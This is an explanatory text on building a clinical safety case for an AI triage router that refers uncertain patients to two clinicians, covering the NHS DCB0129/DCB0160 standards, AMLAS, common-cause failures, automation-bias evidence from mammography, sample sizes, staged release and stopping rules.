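A safety case starts with one large claim and splits it into smaller ones until each is small enough to test. Every claim needs a context, an argument, evidence and a list of doubts. Here is an example for one small claim about a router:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the router asks two clinicians, both answer within 10 minutes |
| Context | This emergency department, with its current staff |
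| Argument | If replies were fast enough on every kind of shift, they should stay fast enough while staffing stays the same |
| Evidence | Reply times for 2,000 test requests |
| Doubt | The test included no night with a major accident |

Safety engineers call a doubt a "defeater" if the claim would be false were the doubt correct. The hospital could address this one by running a drill, or by excluding major accidents from the claim and writing a separate plan for them.

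Engineers often draw the whole argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case should start with development and last until the system is retired.

### The NHS standards

Two English standards require a safety case for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, must carry out the assessments.

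Each assessment includes a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong. For a router, one hazard would be that both clinicians rate an urgent patient as non-urgent. The log would list possible causes, such as a record that lacks a second blood pressure reading, and the likely severity and frequency of harm. It would also include the controls, such as a nurse rechecking everyone in the waiting room after 30 minutes, and the person responsible.

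A manufacturer can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each organisation needs its own DCB0160 assessment. For a multi-clinician router, the hospital's document must contain most of the argument, because the manufacturer can't know who will be on shift or how quickly they will answer. Some risks can also be missing from both documents. NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report*, which concerns guidance for connecting decision-support software, leaves the risks of building the software to manufacturers and the risks of using it to healthcare organisations. With a router, the supplier might assume that the hospital will provide two independent clinicians, while the hospital assumes that the supplier has tested the combination.

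Many products are in use without either safety case. In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Among the deployed products for which they got safety data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. No central body monitors compliance. When a safety case is missing, nobody can check its reasoning, though that doesn't prove the product is unsafe.

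The standards also have limited legal force. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on IT suppliers. NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly because they do not adequately address AI. The public consultation closes on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Meeting ISO 14971, the international standard on risk in medical devices, does not exempt a manufacturer from DCB0129, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service.

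### AMLAS

The NHS standards cover health software in general. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers machine learning in particular. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the machine-learning component must meet.
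2. Turn them into measurable targets, such as a maximum rate of missed cases.
3. Collect suitable data and check them.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify that it meets the targets.
6. Install it in the wider system and test it there.

Each stage of AMLAS has a template argument for the developer to fill in. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, examined how well AMLAS suits healthcare, where regulators had designed their rules for software that follows fixed instructions. The University of York reports that the review's partners found AMLAS close to actual practice but needing extra guidance for healthcare. It also notes that there is little published literature to support effective assurance of healthcare AI.

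That extra guidance is NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. One of the methods it lists for finding hazards is to apply the words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect" to each flow of information. When these are applied to a router's request to a clinician, "omission" and "late" suggest obvious hazards. "Early" suggests a less obvious one. The router could send the case before the nurse has entered the vital signs, so that both clinicians judge the same incomplete record.

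AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so the wider safety case must show that they are right. Hawkins and colleagues also allow developers to set lower targets for the software when something else provides a backup, and tell them to account for human fallback and automation bias. This is reasonable, but it could go badly wrong for a router. If the developer lowers the software's targets because two clinicians will check its doubtful cases, the safety argument depends on how often both clinicians miss the same patient.

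The best-known clinical example, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), examined a single piece of software, the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. The researchers defined four hazards with the help of clinical experts, described scenarios in which a recommendation would be unsafe, and retrained the system to avoid them. The new version was safer on past intensive care records and performed as well as before. That is useful evidence about the recommendations, but it doesn't show what clinicians would do with them.

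### Five claims for a router with two clinicians

Take the router from the earlier example in which under-triage carries a loss of 150 units. It sends patients with a 5.5% to 15.1% chance of being urgent to two clinicians at the same time, and a patient counts as urgent if either clinician says so. The top claim could be:

*In this department, this version of the router misses fewer urgent patients than present triage does, without making other patients wait dangerously long.*

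The context would exclude patients who need immediate lifesaving treatment, since they should never wait for a router. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing a new system with the existing one as one way to decide how much risk is acceptable. The top claim then divides into five smaller ones.

| Claim | Hazard | Evidence required | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router spots the cases that need help | It sends an urgent patient to the waiting room without asking anyone | Later outcomes for all the patients it did not refer, in each main patient group | A group whose risk it underestimates, such as people on certain diabetes drugs |
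| The clinicians answer in time | The patient gets worse before a reply arrives | The slowest reply times on the busiest shifts | Both clinicians are treating the same emergency |
| Their errors are independent enough | Both miss the same patient | Both clinicians' answers on the same urgent patients | They jointly miss more than 2.7% of urgent patients |
| Someone acts on the combined answer | A screen shows "urgent" but the patient stays in the waiting room | The time from answer to treatment | No bed is free, or nobody reads the alert |
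| The hospital watches performance | Results get worse and nobody notices | A test of how quickly staff would detect a known change | The hospital can't find out what happened to patients it sent home |

All five have to hold, and small failures add up. Suppose 1,000 urgent patients should be referred to two clinicians, but the router sends 20 of them to the waiting room. If each clinician independently misses 10% of urgent cases, both will miss about 10 of the other 980. If 1% of the remaining patients get an answer too late, and nobody acts on a correct answer for another 1%, that adds about 19 failures. The system fails about 49 patients in total, compared with the 10 expected from multiplying the two clinicians' miss rates.

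The failures may also happen at the same time. On a crowded night, clinicians reply more slowly and probably rely more on the software's opinion, and fewer beds are free for patients they rate as urgent. Yearly averages could look acceptable even if most of the harm happened on a few such nights, so the hospital should report the busiest shifts separately.

### Checking the cases nobody saw

The first claim is hard to test because the dangerous cases are rare. Suppose 0.3% of the patients whom the router sends straight to the waiting room are urgent. If clinicians reviewed a random 1,000 of these patients, they would see only about three urgent ones. A random sample is still useful for keeping the router's estimates of clinicians up to date, but finding the urgent patients it missed requires following up everyone the router did not refer.

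NHS Digital also warns that a high overall score can hide poor results on rare conditions, because there may be too few cases of them to affect the score. The hospital therefore needs to decide in advance which patient groups matter most and collect enough cases from each.

### When no clinician answers

The router needs a fallback for requests that go unanswered. For the example patient, who has an 8% chance of being urgent, sending them to the waiting room has an expected loss of 12.00, while treating them as urgent has an expected loss of 1.84. So if neither clinician answers by the deadline, the system should treat the patient as urgent.

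If one clinician has answered "not urgent" and the other hasn't replied, the chance that the patient is urgent has fallen to about 1%. The expected loss is now 1.52 for the waiting room and 1.98 for treating the patient as urgent, so the single answer can stand. (If under-triage carried a loss above about 195 units, treating the patient as urgent would be better here too.)

This fallback works when requests occasionally go unanswered, but not during a rush. When both clinicians answer, they rate about a third of patients like this one as urgent. If nobody answers, the fallback rates all of them as urgent, which triples the number of urgent ratings in this group when the department can least cope. The safety case should therefore set a limit on unanswered requests, after which the hospital calls in another clinician or returns this group to ordinary nurse triage.

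### Common causes

Engineers use "common-cause failure" to mean the defeat of several safeguards at once by a single event or weakness. In triage, the cause might be a misleading note in the record, a drug that hides the usual signs, or something neither clinician learned to look for.

Suppose each clinician misses 10% of urgent patients. If all the misses are independent, the two clinicians jointly miss 10% × 10% = 1%. Now suppose a fifth of each clinician's misses have a shared cause, which makes both of them miss the patient. That accounts for 2% of urgent patients. Each clinician misses roughly another 8% independently, so they jointly miss about:

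2% + (8% × 8%) = 2.6%

A fairly modest overlap therefore raises the number of joint misses by a factor of 2.6. Adding more clinicians hardly helps:

| Clinicians asked | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

If their errors were independent, three clinicians would all miss 1 urgent patient in 1,000. With the shared cause of error, they would miss about 20 in 1,000, and adding similar clinicians could not bring the number below that. Adding a clinician who examines the patient could, if the shared cause is something in the record.

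The example also defines "independent enough". In the earlier calculation, asking two clinicians stopped being worthwhile once they jointly missed about 2.7% of urgent patients. At 2.6%, the expected loss from asking both is 1.83, just below the 1.84 from treating the patient as urgent without asking anyone. The third claim therefore fails once slightly more than a fifth of the misses have a shared cause.

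### What mammography shows about overlapping safeguards

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed a similar problem in breast screening. The computer aid they studied marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that a reader won't overlook them. Reader and aid act as overlapping safeguards, because the system detects a cancer's signs if either one does. If the two examine the image separately, the chance that both miss those signs is:

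P(both miss) = P(aid misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the cases that are hard for one clinician are also hard for the other. It is zero if their misses are independent and positive if they struggle with the same cases, which can happen even if neither influences the other. In the two-clinician example, the product is 1% and the covariance adds 1.6 percentage points.

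Strigini and colleagues used made-up but realistic figures to show how difficult cancers affect the miss rate. A reader working with the aid missed 14.3% of easy cancers and 60.5% of difficult ones. If 10% of cancers were difficult, the overall miss rate was 18.9%. Making the aid ten times less likely to miss easy cancers cut this only to 18.7%, because readers usually found those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers cut it to 17.1%, although they were much rarer.

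The mix of cases matters even more for a router, because it is meant to select doubtful cases. If half the cancers in this example were difficult, the same reader and aid would miss 37% of the cancers.

The formula also assumes that the safeguards don't affect each other. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) found signs that they do. Twenty readers used an aid on 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer, and another 19 readers saw the same images without it. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the aid missed.

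| What the aid did with the cancer | Correct decisions without the aid | Correct decisions with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only the wrong areas | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

Readers did worst with the aid when it had marked nothing, perhaps because they took the lack of marks to mean that the woman was healthy. Different people read with and without the aid, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so some of the gap could reflect skill. The test set also had far more aid failures than readers would meet at work. But the gap remained (54% without the aid and 33% with it) after the researchers left out six cancers that were probably invisible on the images.

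An earlier trial of the same aid found no significant effect on readers' average performance. An average can hide harm to some decisions if others improve. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) later reanalysed the trial's data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, using a method designed to detect such effects.

The evidence on independence for a router should therefore come from pairs of clinicians working with the screens, messages and time pressure they would have in practice.

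### How many patients would prove it?

Suppose a hospital wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent patients. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misses among n urgent patients would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. The hospital would need to see about 3,000 urgent patients without a miss. If 8% of arrivals are urgent, that means about 37,500 arrivals.

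A department with 50,000 arrivals a year would take nine months to see that many. With a single miss, it would need about 4,750 urgent patients, or 59,000 arrivals. If the claim covers only patients the router sends to two clinicians, and they make up a fifth of arrivals, the department would need 187,500 arrivals even with no misses, which would take almost four years. By then the supplier would probably have changed the software several times, and each change could make the earlier evidence less relevant.

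Even a sample of 3,000 urgent patients would reveal little about smaller groups within it. If 5% of them took a particular diabetes drug, that group would have 150 patients, and finding no misses among them would show only that the group's miss rate is probably below 2%.

A target of 1 in 1,000 is also unrealistic for two clinicians who each miss 10%. Even if their mistakes were fully independent, both would miss about 30 of the 3,000. Current triage is also far from the target. In the Californian records described earlier, nurses missed about a third of patients who later needed a critical intervention, although some of those patients probably looked well on arrival.

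A more useful test would be whether the pair jointly misses fewer than 2.7% of urgent patients, the rate at which asking them stops being worthwhile. In theory, 110 urgent patients without a joint miss would be enough to show this. But a good pair with a true joint-miss rate of 1% would have at least one joint miss among 110 patients about two-thirds of the time, so the test would reject most such pairs.

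A better test uses more patients and allows a few misses. With 500 urgent patients and no more than seven joint misses, the hospital could be 95% confident that the joint-miss rate is below 2.7%. A pair with a true rate of 1% would pass about 87% of the time, compared with about 5% for a pair with a true rate of 2.6%. If 8% of patients are urgent, the test needs 6,250 patients of the kind the router sends to two clinicians, which would take about seven and a half months in the department above.

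Multiplying the clinicians' separate miss rates would need far fewer patients, but it would assume the independence that the hospital is trying to prove.

### Releasing the router in stages

A hospital can collect much of this evidence before the router affects anyone's care. Sagentia Innovation (2023) describes two early steps, a test on the hospital's own past records and a "silent trial". In the trial, the software processes real patients as they arrive but doesn't influence decisions, and the hospital later compares its output with the patients' outcomes.

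Silent running is a good test of whether the router spots the right cases, and it shows how many requests clinicians would get on a busy night. Clinicians could also answer a sample of those requests for research, to show how often they miss the same patients. But they may be less careful when their answers don't affect care, and silent running can't show whether staff would act on an answer.

A cautious next stage would let the two clinicians raise a patient's urgency above the nurse's rating but not lower it. Their answers couldn't send an urgent patient to the waiting room, although extra false alarms could still delay other patients. If that went well, the hospital could let the system lower ratings too, at first only on shifts with a spare senior clinician.

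British regulation is moving in this direction. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), published by the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, summarises the Commission's recommendations to the agency. They include staged authorisation, which the Commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates, and continuous monitoring after release. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026).

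### When to stop

The hospital should investigate every joint miss, but it needs a rule for stopping the system that isn't triggered by a single miss. In a department with 50,000 arrivals a year, about 800 urgent patients a year would go to two clinicians, and a pair with a true joint miss rate of 1% would miss about eight of them. Stopping at the first miss would shut down a well-functioning system roughly every six or seven weeks.

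The hospital could pause the router if there are more than ten joint misses in a block of 500 urgent patients. A pair with a true joint-miss rate of 1% would trigger this by chance about 1% of the time, while a pair with a true rate of 2.6% would trigger it about three times in four. However, each block takes more than seven months to fill, so the hospital also needs faster warning signs.

Disagreement between the clinicians is one of the fastest signals to monitor. In this department, about 190 patients a week would go to two clinicians. If the clinicians work independently, they should disagree about roughly 48 of those patients. If one clinician starts copying the other in half of the cases, the number falls to about 24, and staff could notice that within a week or two. But a shared cause behind a fifth of the misses would lower the number by less than one a week, which is too little for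 anyone to notice.

Some problems, such as missing vital signs in the router's input or an unplanned change of software version, should trigger an immediate pause. Others, such as a sudden rise in the share of patients referred, call for a same-day check. Such a rise could come from data drift, meaning that current patients or records differ from those in the training data, or simply from a flu outbreak.

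NHS Digital advises manufacturers and hospitals to agree who monitors the system, and to have fail-safes and contingency plans ready because a gradual decline in its performance is hard to spot. The hospital also needs a safe way to stop using the router. If nurses haven't triaged these patients without it for two years, switching it off on a crowded evening would create a new hazard, so the hospital should practise switching it off on quiet days.

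### Can the authors of a safety case be objective?

People usually write a safety case because they want to use the system. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this invites confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She proposed looking instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

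In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers. They had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A hospital could easily make the same mistake by assuming that two clinicians must be safer than one.

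The Haddon-Cave review proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, so that the people who run a system would use them. Defenders of safety cases also point out that bias exists whether or not anyone writes the argument down, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders something to challenge.

That reply is convincing only if an outsider does attack it. The hospital could have a separate team look for urgent patients whom both clinicians would miss, and let that team delay the launch. The hospital should also record before the test what result would defeat each claim. If it has committed to "no more than seven joint misses among 500 urgent patients", it can't easily explain away an eighth. These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence on how much they, or safety cases in general, reduce harm to patients.
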